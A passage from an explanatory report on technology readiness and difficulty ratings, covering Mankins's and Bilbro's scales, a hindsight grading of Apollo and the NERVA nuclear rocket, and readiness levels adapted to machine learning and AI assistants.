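| 3 | High | 80% | At least two, early enough to switch to another subsystem | Fires tens of times |
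| 4 | Very high | 50% | Several, early enough to switch to another system concept | Breathes air and fires hundreds of times |
| 5 | Needs a fundamental breakthrough | 10–20% | Basic research first | None given |

The higher a technology's difficulty grade, the more of the system may have to change if it fails. A project may have to replace a subsystem if a grade 3 technology fails, or redesign the whole system if a grade 4 technology fails.

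Like a readiness level, the grade depends on the application. In an interview with Lab to Market Leadership, Mankins compared a satellite that has to last about five years in low Earth orbit with a Mars orbiter that has to last 20 years. Both need solar arrays and computers, but the orbiter's must also withstand far more radiation.

The chances of success apply to a "normal" research effort, which Mankins did not define. A crash program might have a better chance. The grades also don't include an estimate of time, so a technology with a 90% chance of success could still take 20 years.

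### How many approaches to try

Mankins devised the grades after years of managing large collections of technology projects. He had noticed that the harder a problem was, the more "functionally different" ways of solving it a manager needed to have available. If each approach has the same chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one of n approaches succeeds is

chance of success = 1 − (chance that one approach fails)ⁿ

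For a grade 5 technology, where each approach has an 80% chance of failure, five approaches have about a 67% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵), and ten have about 89%. A manager can use the same formula to work out how many approaches a chosen level of confidence requires.

| Grade | Chance that one approach succeeds | Approaches needed for 95% | Approaches needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
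| 1 | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 90% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 80% | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 5, upper end | 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 5, lower end | 10% | 29 | 44 |

Mankins's advice to pursue at least two approaches at grade 3 fits a target of about a 95% chance of success. At grade 5, the number of approaches needed depends heavily on each one's chance of success, which nobody knows well. An expert could easily mistake a 10% chance for a 20% chance, and the manager would then plan for 14 approaches when 29 were needed.

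A manager can try the approaches one after another or all at once. Mankins's example of the first is Thomas Edison's laboratory, which tested one light bulb after another. His example of the second is the Cold War effort to build long-range missiles, in which the American government developed several rockets in parallel because it feared falling behind the Soviet Union.

Suppose each approach takes three years and has a 20% chance of success, and the manager can afford up to five. Trying all five at once takes three years. On average, trying them one at a time and stopping at the first success takes about ten years, but the manager pays for only 3.4 approaches instead of five. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67% either way.

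Mankins sees the same pattern in AI today. He said companies are spending "stupendous amounts of money" on a very hard problem, and competitors are pursuing many parallel paths because so much depends on being first. He did not grade the problem or say how different the paths are. He also thinks prizes suit problems with a high degree of difficulty, where for an easy one "you'd just buy", because prizes induce competing inventors to try different approaches.

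### When approaches fail together

Approaches to the same problem often share an assumption, and they all fail if it is wrong. Mankins points out that a space elevator, a cable reaching from the ground into space, would need about 70,000 kilometers of fiber made of a single molecule. Teams with different elevator designs would all fail if nobody could make the fiber.

Suppose a shared assumption has a 50% chance of being wrong and, if it is right, each approach has an independent 40% chance of success. A single approach still has a 20% chance overall (0.5 × 0.4), but adding approaches helps much less than before.

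| Approaches | Chance of success if independent | Chance of success with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |

If s is the chance of a flaw shared by all n approaches, and f is the chance that each one independently fails without such a flaw, the chance that at least one succeeds is (1 − s) × (1 − fⁿ). Adding more approaches can't raise this above 1 − s. After the first few, the manager would do better to spend money on testing the shared assumption, or on an approach that doesn't depend on it.

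Failures are also a worse sign when the approaches may share a flaw. If the approaches are independent, a sixth still has a 20% chance after five have failed. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, five failures raise the chance that it is wrong from 50% to about 93%, and the sixth approach has about a 3% chance. A manager who tries approaches one at a time can change direction after these failures, but one who started ten at once has already committed the money.

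Mankins's grades don't measure how likely approaches are to fail together. A manager has to judge that separately, and experts who all trained in the same field may share the assumption that the approaches depend on.

### The advancement degree of difficulty

NASA's handbook uses a more detailed measure, the advancement degree of difficulty, which James Bilbro, an engineering consultant, developed from Mankins's idea. *Using the Advancement Degree of Difficulty as an input to Risk Management* (Bilbro, 2008) defines nine levels according to whether the developers have done anything similar before.

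| Level | Risk | How the work compares with the developers' experience | Approaches to pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | The item exists and needs minor changes at most | One |
| 2 | 10% | The item exists but needs major changes | One |
| 3 | 20% | New, but well within their experience | One |
| 4 | 30% | New, but comparable to past work across the board | One |
| 5 | 40% | New, but comparable in all critical areas | Two |
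| 6 | 50% | New, and comparable in only some critical areas | Two |
| 7 | 70% | New, and comparable in only some critical areas | Several |
| 8 | 80% | New, and similar only in the broadest sense | Several |
| 9 | 90% | Outside all existing experience | Basic research first |

Assessors go through the design from the whole system down to its components. For each element, they ask about design and analysis, manufacturing, software, testing and operations. Most of the questions are about whether the developers have the people, skills, tools and facilities to do the work. One company might therefore rate a part at level 3 while another, which has never built anything like it, rates the same part at level 7.

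The assessors then estimate how likely something is to go wrong and how much money and time it would take to prevent it. Unlike Mankins's grades, the figures from Bilbro's method can go into a manager's budget and schedule.

The percentages look more like rough labels than observed rates. At level 4, Bilbro recommends a single approach and expects it to succeed with "a high degree of confidence", although the stated risk is 30%. Mankins wants at least two approaches when the chance of failure is only 20%. They may have meant different things by risk, since Bilbro's adverse event could be a delay rather than outright failure. The wording about the developers' experience is also the same at levels 6 and 7, yet the stated risks differ by 20 percentage points.

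### Where the rating enters a project

In NASA's process, assessors give every part a readiness level, then rate how hard it will be to advance the parts that are not mature enough. They make the first rating while the project is still a concept, and engineers use it for preliminary estimates of cost, schedule and risk. Later ratings help engineers write the technology development plan, which includes alternative approaches, fallback designs and ways to reduce the required performance if a technology falls short.

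The last assessment, just before the preliminary design review, covers only readiness levels. The difficulty rating is most useful earlier, when managers can still choose another technology or start a second approach.

Funaro and Alexander, who worked on technology assessment at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, report in *Technology Alignment and Portfolio Prioritization (TAPP)* (2015) that NASA has used several methods for this step, including rounds of expert opinion and formal ways of weighing many criteria. They warn that such methods can be labor-intensive and contain "parochial bias", which here could mean that specialists favor their own field. They were developing an alternative, so they had a reason to stress the drawbacks.

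### Combining maturity, difficulty and need

Mankins's integrated technology index, which he proposed for ranking competing designs, combines three ratings. As Fernandez (2010), in *Contextual Role of TRLs and MRLs in Technology Management*, describes it, the index starts with the number of readiness levels each technology still has to climb. It multiplies this gap by the technology's degree of difficulty and by its need value, a rating of how important the technology is to the system, and averages the results:

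index = sum of (levels to climb × difficulty × need) / number of technologies

A higher index means a harder design. To judge how much a technology is needed, Mankins recommends building a simple physical and economic model of the whole system and changing one number at a time. In a satellite that collects solar power and beams it to Earth, a more efficient transmitter might sharply cut the cost of electricity, while an equal improvement to another part might barely change it.

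The index multiplies and averages ordinal ratings, so it has the same problem as the system readiness level. Averaging can also hide a breakthrough that the whole design depends on. Suppose two designs each have three technologies rated essential, which is a need value of 5.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| First technology (levels × difficulty × need) | 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 | 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 |
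| Second technology | 1 × 1 × 5 = 5 | 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 |
| Third technology | 1 × 1 × 5 = 5 | 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 |
| Index | 28 | 30 |
| Chance that all three succeed | 20% | 73% |

The last row uses the chances of success that Mankins gives for each grade, with 20% for grade 5, and assumes one approach to each technology. Design A is far more likely to fail, even though its lower index makes it look slightly easier. Adding more easy technologies to it would lower its index further without making the breakthrough any more likely.

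Mankins also presents the same ratings in a way that avoids this problem. He plots each technology on a chart of how likely it is to fail against how much damage the failure would do. The first technology in design A would stand out on this chart.

Mankins said in an interview that the index works really well and that he still uses it, but he offered no data. He also warned that readiness assessments and his related methods are not "a calculation tool", and called a readiness level of 4.77 "just stupid". He sees assessment as a continuing negotiation between the people who develop a technology and those who will use it.

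### Whether the ratings are accurate

All of these measures depend on expert judgment, and Mankins's 1998 paper gives no data for its percentages. Someone could test the percentages by recording the grades of many technologies before work begins and counting how many reach their goals. If the percentages are right, about 80% of those at grade 3 should succeed. Nobody seems to have published such a test for either scale.

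The closest evidence is about cost. *Advanced Estimating Methodologies for Conceptual Stage Development* (Chuck Alexander, 2020) examined about 425 projects from a NASA database that were rated on Mankins's scale. Costs are in millions of 2019 dollars.

| Grade | Projects | Average cost | Median cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 18 | 10 | 18 |
| 2 | 153 | 32 | 13 | 52 |
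| 3 | 174 | 45 | 20 | 112 |
| 4 | 76 | 57 | 26 | 85 |
| 5 | 6 | 80 | 58 | 73 |

Both the average and the median cost rise at every grade, so the grades carry some information. But costs within each grade vary enormously. Alexander reports an adjusted R² above 0.7 for a regression of cost on grade, which can't describe individual projects with a spread this wide. The averages and standard deviations in the table imply that grade accounts for only about 2% of the variation in cost between projects. A costly project also wasn't necessarily likely to fail.

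Six projects at grade 5 would be far too few to check the chance of success, even if their outcomes were known. All six would fail about a quarter of the time if the true chance were 20%, and about half the time if it were 10%.

There is even less evidence for Bilbro's scale. *Advanced Estimating Methodologies for Conceptual-Stage Development* (Alexander, 2023) reports that too few of the nearly 3,000 projects in the database had an advancement degree of difficulty rating to allow analysis.

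Estimates of a project's chance of success may be biased. *Managerial Differences in Assessing Probabilities of Technical Success for R&D Projects* found that an assessor's relation to a project helped explain the chance of success they gave it. As with readiness levels, the best-informed assessor is often the technology's developer.

The ratings are probably most reliable for familiar work. An engineer who has built ten engines can compare the eleventh with them and check records to see how often such projects ran into trouble. By definition, developers at Bilbro's level 9 and Mankins's grade 5 have little or nothing comparable to consult. An expert can still identify what is missing, such as the fiber for a space elevator, but can't use past successes and failures to calculate the chance that someone will find it.

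## Apollo in 1961 and the nuclear rocket in 1972, graded in hindsight

NASA landed people on the Moon about eight years after President Kennedy proposed it. Over much of the same period, it was also developing a nuclear rocket engine, which has never flown. Because both outcomes are known, grading Apollo as it stood in 1961 and the nuclear rocket as it stood in 1972 shows how well readiness levels would have predicted them.

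### Apollo in May 1961

On May 25, 1961, Kennedy asked Congress to support landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. Nobody seems to have published readiness levels for Apollo's technology at that date. The levels below are hindsight estimates based on NASA's modern definitions and the historical record, with a range where assessors could reasonably differ.

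| What Apollo needed | Level | Range | A dated fact behind the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large F-1 engine | 4 | 3–5 | By early April 1961, a prototype combustion chamber had briefly produced 1.64 million pounds of thrust |
| Liquid-hydrogen upper stages | 4 | 4–5 | No hydrogen engine earned a flight rating until November 1961 |
| Onboard digital guidance | 3 | 2–4 | When Apollo started, pilots still steered aircraft through cables and rods |
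| Heat shield for lunar return speed | 3 | 3–4 | In early 1967, no Apollo capsule had yet re-entered at that speed |
| Rendezvous and docking | 2 | 2–3 | In January 1961, the aircraft maker Grumman began a formal study of a rendezvous in lunar orbit |
| Life support for two weeks | 4 | 3–5 | On May 5, 1961, the first American spaceflight with a crew lasted 15 minutes |
| Lunar lander | 2 | 2–3 | On May 15, 1961, Grumman sent NASA a summary of its study |

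The F-1 powered the first stage of Saturn V, the rocket that took Apollo to the Moon. According to HistoryNet, no other existing engine was powerful enough. A combustion chamber is only part of an engine, so a strict assessor might have rated the F-1 no higher than level 3. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* reports that the design called for a chamber pressure of 1,125 pounds per square inch when engineers had achieved only 520. Combustion also became unstable in about one in ten early runs. Sonny Morea, who managed the engine's development, told NASA that instability would burn through the thrust chamber in milliseconds.

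*Evolution of Pratt & Whitney's cryogenic* recounts the history of the RL10, the first hydrogen engine rated for flight. In May 1961 the RL10 was still in ground tests, and Saturn V's upper stages needed a much larger engine.

A capsule returning from the Moon enters the atmosphere at about 11 kilometers per second, compared with about 7.8 from a low orbit, so its heat shield must handle roughly twice as much energy per kilogram. In *What Made Apollo a Success?*, George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft program, recalls that by early 1967 NASA had tested the heat protection only up to halfway between those two speeds.

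Life support had already worked in space for 15 minutes, but Apollo's had to last up to two weeks, a large enough change to lower its readiness level. NASA describes digital flight control as unheard of when Apollo began. Missiles already carried guidance computers, though, so some assessors might put digital flight control at level 4.

*Lessons from the Lunar Module Program* (Erickson, 2020) describes how Grumman paid for its own study of lunar-orbit rendezvous. In this plan, one astronaut stays in orbit around the Moon while two others descend in a small lander, take off again and dock with the waiting spacecraft. Both the lander and the docking existed only on paper in May 1961. One of NASA's tables accepts analysis without an experiment at level 3, so a generous assessor might have rated both at that level.

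Under the weakest-link rule, Apollo as a whole was at level 2, or at most 3. The first landing came on July 20, 1969, eight years and two months after Kennedy's speech.

In Peisen's list of aeronautical technologies, the median time from level 2 to level 9 was 13.2 years, with a range from 2.6 to 44. Apollo was faster than the median but well within the range. It was also a harder case, because it needed many technologies to be ready together, while Peisen timed individual technologies.

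The slippage curve from Dubos and colleagues would have been a worse guide. They fitted it to programs that started at level 4 or above, and the seven grades average roughly level 3, so extending it that far is speculative. At level 3, the curve gives an average slippage of about 155%, which would have moved a landing due by the end of 1969 to 1983, but NASA beat the deadline by five months.

### What the grades left out

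Nothing in the plan for Apollo depended on a scientific discovery. Erickson recounts that studies by a NASA committee, which Low chaired in the winter of 1960–61, showed that a landing was feasible before 1970. The closest thing to an unknown was the F-1 engine's instability, which engineers could not predict, but they could test each change by firing the engine again. Engineers cannot test a space elevator this way until someone makes the fiber it needs.

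Engineers could also list in general terms what a landing required, but they were less certain of the exact parts. NASA's first idea was to send an enormous rocket called Nova straight to the Moon and back, without docking or a separate lander. From November 1961 to June 1962, NASA debated whether to join spacecraft in Earth orbit or in lunar orbit, and chose lunar orbit. An assessor in May 1961 might well have graded Nova and omitted the lander.

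NASA kept these options open, so it could choose the plan that needed the smaller rocket. Companies also competed. Grumman lost a NASA study contract for the lander to Convair in early 1962, continued its work with its own money, and in November won the contract to build it.

Pursuing alternatives can greatly improve the odds of success. Suppose each of the seven technologies had an 80% chance of success with a single approach, Mankins's figure for high difficulty. The chance that all seven succeed would be only 21% (0.8⁷). A second, independent approach to each would raise the individual chances to 96% and the combined chance to 75% (0.96⁷). These odds are hypothetical for Apollo, and NASA did not have a second approach to everything, including the F-1 engine, for which it had no substitute.

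NASA also tested extensively, which Low considered the most important reason the Apollo spacecraft were so reliable. Engineers dropped command modules onto land 48 times and into water 52 times, and kept lunar modules in heated and cooled vacuum chambers for 2,652 hours. They also shook and heated components that were otherwise ready to install. About 5% failed the vibration tests and 10% failed the thermal ones. Low thought that if those parts had failed in flight, NASA would probably still have been waiting for its first Moon landing.

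The F-1 shows how steadily such work could raise a technology's level. NASA ran the first long test at full thrust in May 1962, fired the first stage's five engines together for 6.5 seconds in April 1965, and first flew them in November 1967.

Even in early 1967, neither Saturn V nor the lander had flown, and no astronaut had been to space in an Apollo capsule. The rocket and the lander were probably at about level 6, two and a half years before the landing. In Peisen's list, the median time from level 6 to level 9 was 5.4 years.

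The last steps did not go smoothly. Saturn V's first flight, Apollo 4, was almost perfect, but its second, Apollo 6, suffered major failures from unnoticed defects. When the lander fell behind schedule in 1968, NASA sent Apollo 8 to orbit the Moon without one to practice the rest of the journey. Managers could change the order of the flights, and a readiness level does not measure that flexibility.

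### The nuclear rocket

In a nuclear thermal rocket, pumps send hydrogen through a reactor, which heats it to more than 2,500 kelvin, and the hot gas escapes through a nozzle. According to *Raising Nuclear Thermal Propulsion (NTP) Technology Readiness Above 3* (Gerrish, 2014), the rocket gets about twice as much push from each kilogram of propellant as a chemical rocket does. Engineers have long considered it for taking people to Mars.

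The Atomic Energy Commission started Project Rover in 1955 to develop the reactors, and NASA started NERVA (Nuclear Engine for Rocket Vehicle Application) in 1961 to turn them into a complete engine. According to NASA, the early Kiwi reactors were tested in Nevada from 1959 to 1964, the first NERVA reactor in September 1964, and a second-generation engine, the XE, in 1969. The XE produced about 55,000 pounds of thrust, restarted 28 times and ran at full power for 11 minutes.

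Later reviewers have published readiness levels for this program. Gerrish, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that the technology rose from level 2 to level 6. In *Subscale Maturation of Advanced Reactor Technologies (SMART)* (2022), Searight, Palomares and colleagues put both the reactor and its fuel at level 6. NASA had prepared the specifications for a flight engine, which was meant to raise the technology to level 7.

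Level 6 may be slightly generous. The flight engine had to run for at least ten hours and start 60 times, but the longest-running reactor in the NERVA series, the NRX-A6, ran for 62 minutes. Searight and colleagues report that fuel failed in nearly every early reactor test, either by cracking or through corrosion by the hot hydrogen. Engineers later reduced the damage, but they never showed that the fuel could survive many restarts at full power, pressure and flow. A strict assessor might have chosen level 5. Gerrish and Searight's team were also working toward new nuclear rockets, so they had some reason to present the old program as a success.

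Even at level 5, the nuclear rocket in 1972 was further up the scale than the lunar lander had been in 1961. But its funding had been falling since the late 1960s, and the government canceled it in 1973 before any flight test. An early plan to test a reactor in space, on the third stage of an Apollo rocket, was never carried out.

No nuclear thermal rocket had flown by late November 2026. The News International's *NASA's nuclear-powered journey to Mars is taking shape with new plans* (2026) notes that earlier missions used nuclear sources only for electricity and warmth. The next planned flight, Space Reactor-1 Freedom, is due to launch in 2028, but NASA (2026) describes it as a demonstration of nuclear electric propulsion, in which a reactor generates electricity for the thrusters instead of heating the propellant directly.

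The longest time from level 6 to level 9 in Peisen's list was 19 years, but the nuclear thermal rocket has now gone more than 50 years without reaching level 9. A forecaster who relied on the list would have missed this possibility because of the list's survivorship bias.

### How a technology loses its level

Gerrish was trying to raise the nuclear rocket above level 3, although it had reached level 6 more than 40 years earlier. In the meantime, designers had changed the engine's operating cycle and fuel recipe. Most of the old test facilities had decayed or disappeared, and only a few of the original experts remained.

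*Considerations for Nuclear Thermal Propulsion Reactor Technology Readiness Level Advancement* (Palomares, Werner and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons why the old reactors often can't simply return to use. Modern missions need reactors that run hotter and last longer. Manufacturers no longer have some of the original materials and methods. US policy now favors uranium enriched to less than 20% uranium-235, whereas the old reactors used about 93%, which is weapons grade. With a different fuel, engineers have to redesign the reactor, and the old test results no longer fully apply.

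Apollo's own technology has had the same problem. When NASA adapted the J-2, a hydrogen engine from the Saturn V, for a later Moon program, engineers had to develop and certify much of it again because of the changes. A level therefore describes a specific design, and the people who can build it, at a given time. If a project stops for decades, the distance to its goal can grow even if no one discovers a flaw in the design.

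### Money and political will

Apollo had both on a scale that few projects have matched. Erickson puts its contractor workforce in 1965 at 376,700, more than ten times NASA's own staff. The first contract for the lander, in 1963, was for $388 million, and by the end of 1972 NASA had spent $2.29 billion on it. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first contract covered only six landers and Grumman eventually built 12 for flight, plus others for testing. Still, NASA kept to the schedule partly by accepting much higher costs. Erickson lists among the program's lessons that innovation came before schedule, and schedule before cost.

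Money shortened Apollo mainly by letting people work on many things at once. According to Low, design, testing and flight often overlapped, so engineers had to correct a fault from one mission in the roughly six weeks before the next. In one such case, the fuel cell's maker, the spacecraft's builder and NASA worked together to solve an oscillating temperature in a fuel cell within weeks. Low thought the problem might have taken a year or more as an ordinary research assignment.

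The nuclear rocket was also expensive. Searight and colleagues estimate that it cost $8.8 billion in 2021 dollars, or about $11 billion if they adjust for inflation from 1967 instead of 1973. By the end, it had no mission. The XE engine was succeeding on the test stand in 1969 while the program's budget was shrinking.

Lal and Myers (2025), in *Weighing the Future*, see this as the usual reason for failure in the American space nuclear program, which has not flown a reactor since 1965. They argue that mission planners won't rely on a technology they have not seen working, and that without a planned mission the money runs out before anyone can show that it works. They think an ambitious project needs central leadership, large and stable funding, and sustained urgency to succeed, all of which Apollo had at least until the first landing.

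A more recent project gives some support to both sides of the argument. In January 2023, NASA and DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, announced a nuclear thermal rocket called DRACO, which they hoped to launch as soon as 2027. DARPA had abandoned it by mid-2025. In The Space Review's *Making a new case for space nuclear power*, Lal says that "nobody was asking for it", so it was easy to drop when problems arose. Rob McHenry, DARPA's deputy director, gives more technical reasons: cheaper launches had made the rocket's efficiency less valuable, nuclear electric propulsion looked better in the long run, and ground tests would have required expensive new facilities. He also thought the program had underestimated the difficulty of launching a reactor.

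McHenry's account suggests that weak demand resulted partly from the technology's remaining problems. Anglia Ruskin University's *Nasa bets big on nuclear to cut journey times to Mars* similarly says that the physics was always sound, but that making the technology safe, affordable and acceptable to regulators was harder. Lal and Myers, whose explanation is more flattering to the technology, wrote their report for the Idaho National Laboratory, which works on nuclear reactors.

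Political will also depends partly on readiness. Kennedy made his decision after NASA's studies had found a landing feasible, and he might not have made it if they had found it infeasible. But the Soviet Union had also put Yuri Gagarin into orbit in April 1961, and a forecaster could not have predicted Congress's response to that from any assessment of American hardware.

### The limits of two chosen cases

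Apollo shows that a program can start at a low readiness level and succeed quickly, and NERVA shows that one can reach a high level and still not succeed. They don't show how often either happens, because both are famous cases chosen for their contrast. GAO's 1999 cases would give the opposite impression, since the programs with immature technology tended to run late.

Searight and colleagues provide a slightly wider sample. They graded five American nuclear propulsion programs at the time of cancellation.

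| Program | Years | Reactor level | Fuel level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover/NERVA | 1955–1973 | 6 | 6 |
| Pluto, for a cruise missile | 1957–1964 | 6 | 6 |
| General Electric 710 | 1962–1968 | 4 | 5 |
| Argonne nuclear rocket | 1963–1966 | 3 | 5 |
| Space Nuclear Thermal Propulsion | 1987–1994 | 3 | 5 |

None of the five programs flew, regardless of its readiness level. The Pluto reactor worked at full power on the ground, but by then ballistic missiles had made a nuclear cruise missile less important, and people worried about the radioactive material it would scatter in flight. The five programs used related technology and were backed by the same government, so they are much weaker evidence than five unrelated projects would be.

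It is also hard to judge how likely Apollo was to succeed, because the landing could have happened whether its chance in 1961 was 90% or 30%. Thomas Stafford, who commanded Apollo 10, told the National Academy of Engineering's *Human Spaceflight* (2020) forum that "we were good, but we were lucky, too". Other projects with Apollo's advantages may have failed and attracted less attention.

Hindsight also affects the grades themselves. The seven technologies in the Apollo table come from the plan NASA eventually used, and an assessor who knows that the F-1 became reliable may see more promise in a brief test than engineers did in 1961. It would be fairer to give documents from many projects, including abandoned ones, to assessors who don't know how each project ended. That would be almost impossible for Apollo, because any engineer qualified to grade the lander already knows it worked.

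## Readiness levels for machine learning and AI systems

The Moon's gravity and vacuum were the same in 1969 as in 1961, so a good test of a lunar lander stayed valid for the whole program. Software rarely has such a stable environment. Cheaper computing can make a proven method obsolete, as in Héder's example of the message-checking method SHA-1. A readiness level for information technology therefore needs a date and a description of the environment.

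NASA left software out of its 2020 guide. Other people have tried to adapt readiness levels to machine learning, which adds further difficulties.

### What changes when a system learns

Machine learning developers train a model on examples instead of writing out its rules, so its behavior depends on the data as much as on the code. A model trained on one microscope's images may do badly on another's, even though its code is the same. Many models never get past such problems. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) cites a review that started from more than 2,000 studies of machine learning for Covid-19 and found no model fit for clinical use, because of flawed methods or underlying biases.

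NASA asks developers to predict a test's result and explain any difference from the prediction. Developers of a learned model can seldom predict its answer to a single input, but they can predict a rate, such as the share of images it will classify correctly, only if new images resemble earlier ones.

A good average rate can also hide a serious weakness. If a model classifies 97% of images correctly but all its errors fall on the tenth of images that come from an older scanner, it gets 30% of those images wrong. Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a score of 70% on a face-recognition benchmark might look like proof of level 7 even if most of the errors concern one kind of picture. They suggest requiring something more like 99%. Some uses need a far lower failure rate than that. If failures are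 independent, developers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

Conditions also change after a product is in use. A supplier may change the format of its data, or customers may start to behave differently, sometimes because of the model. For example, pathologists might give a model mainly the slides they find hardest, which are not typical of the slides it was trained on.

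*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem with spacecraft that make some of their own decisions. Engineers can track a component's size, weight and power as it matures, but they have to judge these spacecraft by their decisions, in circumstances that are hard to list in advance. Without that list, they can't be sure that a test environment is relevant.

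### Machine-learning readiness levels

Lavin and colleagues thought that NASA's process was more than most machine-learning teams needed, but that the usual practice of building a model and releasing it quickly was too careless. They designed a lighter version with ten levels, each ending in a review.

| Level | Work and data | What reviewers check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ideas and mathematics; no data needed | Whether the mathematics is valid and the idea new or useful |
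| 1 | Small experiments on sample or synthetic data | Scientific rigor |
| 2 | Tests on benchmarks or simulated data | Whether the results support the earlier claims and others can reproduce them |
| 3 | Cleaner, better-tested prototype code | Software practice and version control |
| 4 | Trial applications on real data | Usefulness, data quality, privacy and security |
| 5 | Handover from researchers to a product team | Product requirements |
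| 6 | Code fit for a product; data from varied sources | Code quality and compliance with the law |
| 7 | Integration with existing systems | Data pipelines, tests and ethics |
| 8 | Tests of the final system | Every requirement, before a decision to release |
| 9 | Use, with continuous monitoring | Whether to return to an earlier level |

The review involves more people as the work advances. At level 0 the head of the research team is enough, while at level 8 everyone with a stake in the product needs a representative. The standard of the code also rises. At level 1, Lavin and colleagues discourage full testing of the code because researchers need to try ideas quickly. By level 8 the team may run the model in "shadow mode", in which it receives real data but nobody acts on its answers.

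The level numbers on this scale don't quite match NASA's. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, equate its levels 0 to 5 with standard technology readiness levels 1 to 6. A company that says its model is at level 5 therefore needs to specify which scale it is using.

Each technology has a record card, which the team updates as the technology advances. The card lists the level, the owners and reviewers, the data, the test results, and the assumptions and known weaknesses that the developers might otherwise not write down.

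The scale also includes planned returns to earlier levels, called switchbacks. If a team changes any part of a released system, that part must return to level 7 or earlier. This partly answers EARTO's complaint that readiness levels suggest steady progress. It also makes forecasts of the time to level 9 less meaningful, since a product may reach and leave that level many times. Lavin and Renard (2020), in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*, suggest that organizations record how long their projects spend at each level and which paths they take. Such records would be valuable, but the paper gives no figures.

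Both papers call the process "proven". Their evidence is a handful of their own projects, with no comparison to similar projects that did not use it.

### One method, two products

One of these projects began at level 0 with a question in geometry. The researchers found that a model that arranges images in hyperbolic space, a kind of curved space, sorts them into a hierarchy without labels. At level 2 they tested this on synthetic images and found that the model could pick out unusual ones.

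From level 3 to level 5, they developed the method for two uses: finding defects in metal surfaces and examining brain tissue for cancer. Reviews at this stage showed that users would need to see how confident the model was and that an expert should stay involved. Lavin and colleagues think that teams often discover such needs only when customers try the product.

The two products then separated. The defect detector reached level 9, but the balance between false alarms and missed defects varied between sites. The team returned the detector to level 4 to apply what they had learned in the field, and later added video inspection. The medical product needed more research at level 6, and a pharmaceutical company took over integrating it into its own systems.

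The medical product's level 4 card reports an accuracy above 97% on the five main brain cancer types. It also states that the images must come from exactly the same sensor as the training images, that changing the source requires retraining the full model, and that nobody has validated the product for other diseases. The card is partly illustrative (it lists "S. Jobs" as a reviewer), but it shows limitations that the level number alone does not convey.

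### Readiness against generality

In a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues kept the nine standard levels but argued that one number can't describe the readiness of an AI technology. Machine translation, for example, can't be assigned a level until someone specifies what it has to translate and how well.

They therefore divide each technology into versions of increasing generality and grade each version separately. When they plot readiness against generality, the line usually falls as generality increases. Among home-cleaning robots, one that only vacuums is at level 9, one that handles varied objects, for instance to fold laundry, is at level 3, and one that does many household chores is at level 1.

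They graded 12 technologies as of 2020, each by the best system anyone had, because digital techniques spread quickly.

| Technology | Narrow version at level 9 | Most general version | Its level in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Fixed knowledge of one field | Broad knowledge and common sense | 1 |
| Recommender systems | Suggestions based on ratings or clicks | Proposing new things to create | 2–4 |
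| Learning by demonstration | One field, many examples | Any field, very few examples | 2 |
| Machine translation | Aids for human translators | High-quality translation of any text | 1 |
| Speech recognition | Set voice commands | Native-level understanding in any conditions | 1–3 |
| Facial recognition | Clear frontal pictures | Poor pictures in uncontrolled settings | 1–3 |
| Text recognition | Standard forms | Ancient or badly damaged texts | 2–6 |
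| Transport scheduling | One kind of transport, planned ahead | Several kinds together, in real time | 3–7 |
| Self-driving cars | Help with steering or braking | No human attention needed | 1–3 |
| Home-cleaning robots | Vacuuming | Many household chores | 1 |
| Negotiation agents | Similar agents and fixed rules | Varied agents, including people | 1–3 |
| Virtual assistants | Set questions on one subject | Open-ended conversation and help | 1–3 |

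The grades are expert judgments. The report describes its 16 reviewers as independent, but ten worked at the same university as one of its authors and four at the European Commission. The researchers gave ranges to account for disagreements and recommended a larger panel with more training.

Each version is also supposed to do everything the previous one does, but this isn't always the case. A laundry-folding robot, for example, can't necessarily vacuum. For cars and some kinds of translation, the horizontal axis measures how much people have to help rather than how general the technology is. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledge this and say they kept the scales these fields already used.

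They read a steep drop between two versions as a sign that progress may need new fundamental research, and a gentle slope as more promising. But both axes are ordinal, so the steepness has no fixed meaning. They acknowledge that splitting one version into several can flatten the line. A new intermediate version may give researchers a useful target, but adding it to the chart doesn't bring the general version any closer.

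Readiness can also depend on the law, because their definition of level 8 includes approval by regulators. In 2020, some authorities were banning facial recognition in crowded public places while the Shanghai metro was using it. The same software could therefore have been at level 9 in Shanghai but unable to pass level 7 in a city with a ban.

The charts also show a problem with EU funding calls that require a particular readiness level. A team can reach a high level by choosing an easy case and tuning its system to it, but the system may not work anywhere else. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues want applicants to state how general their technology is as well as how ready it is.

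### Virtual assistants in 2020 and 2026

The 2020 report rates three versions of the virtual assistant. Simple customer-service chatbots were at level 9. Assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which answered spoken questions on many subjects, were at levels 7 to 9. The most general version was at levels 1 to 3. It would discuss any topic, understand irony and emotion, learn a user's routines and anticipate requests.

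As of late 2026, more than a billion people use AI, and assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can discuss almost any subject. On the 2020 definitions, open-ended conversation is now at level 9. A strict assessor might give the full description a lower grade, because anticipating what a user wants is a less established use. Even so, conversation, the main part of the description, went from level 3 or below to level 9 in six years at most. In Peisen's list of aeronautical technologies, the median time to reach level 9 from level 1, 2 or 3 was 12 to 14 years.

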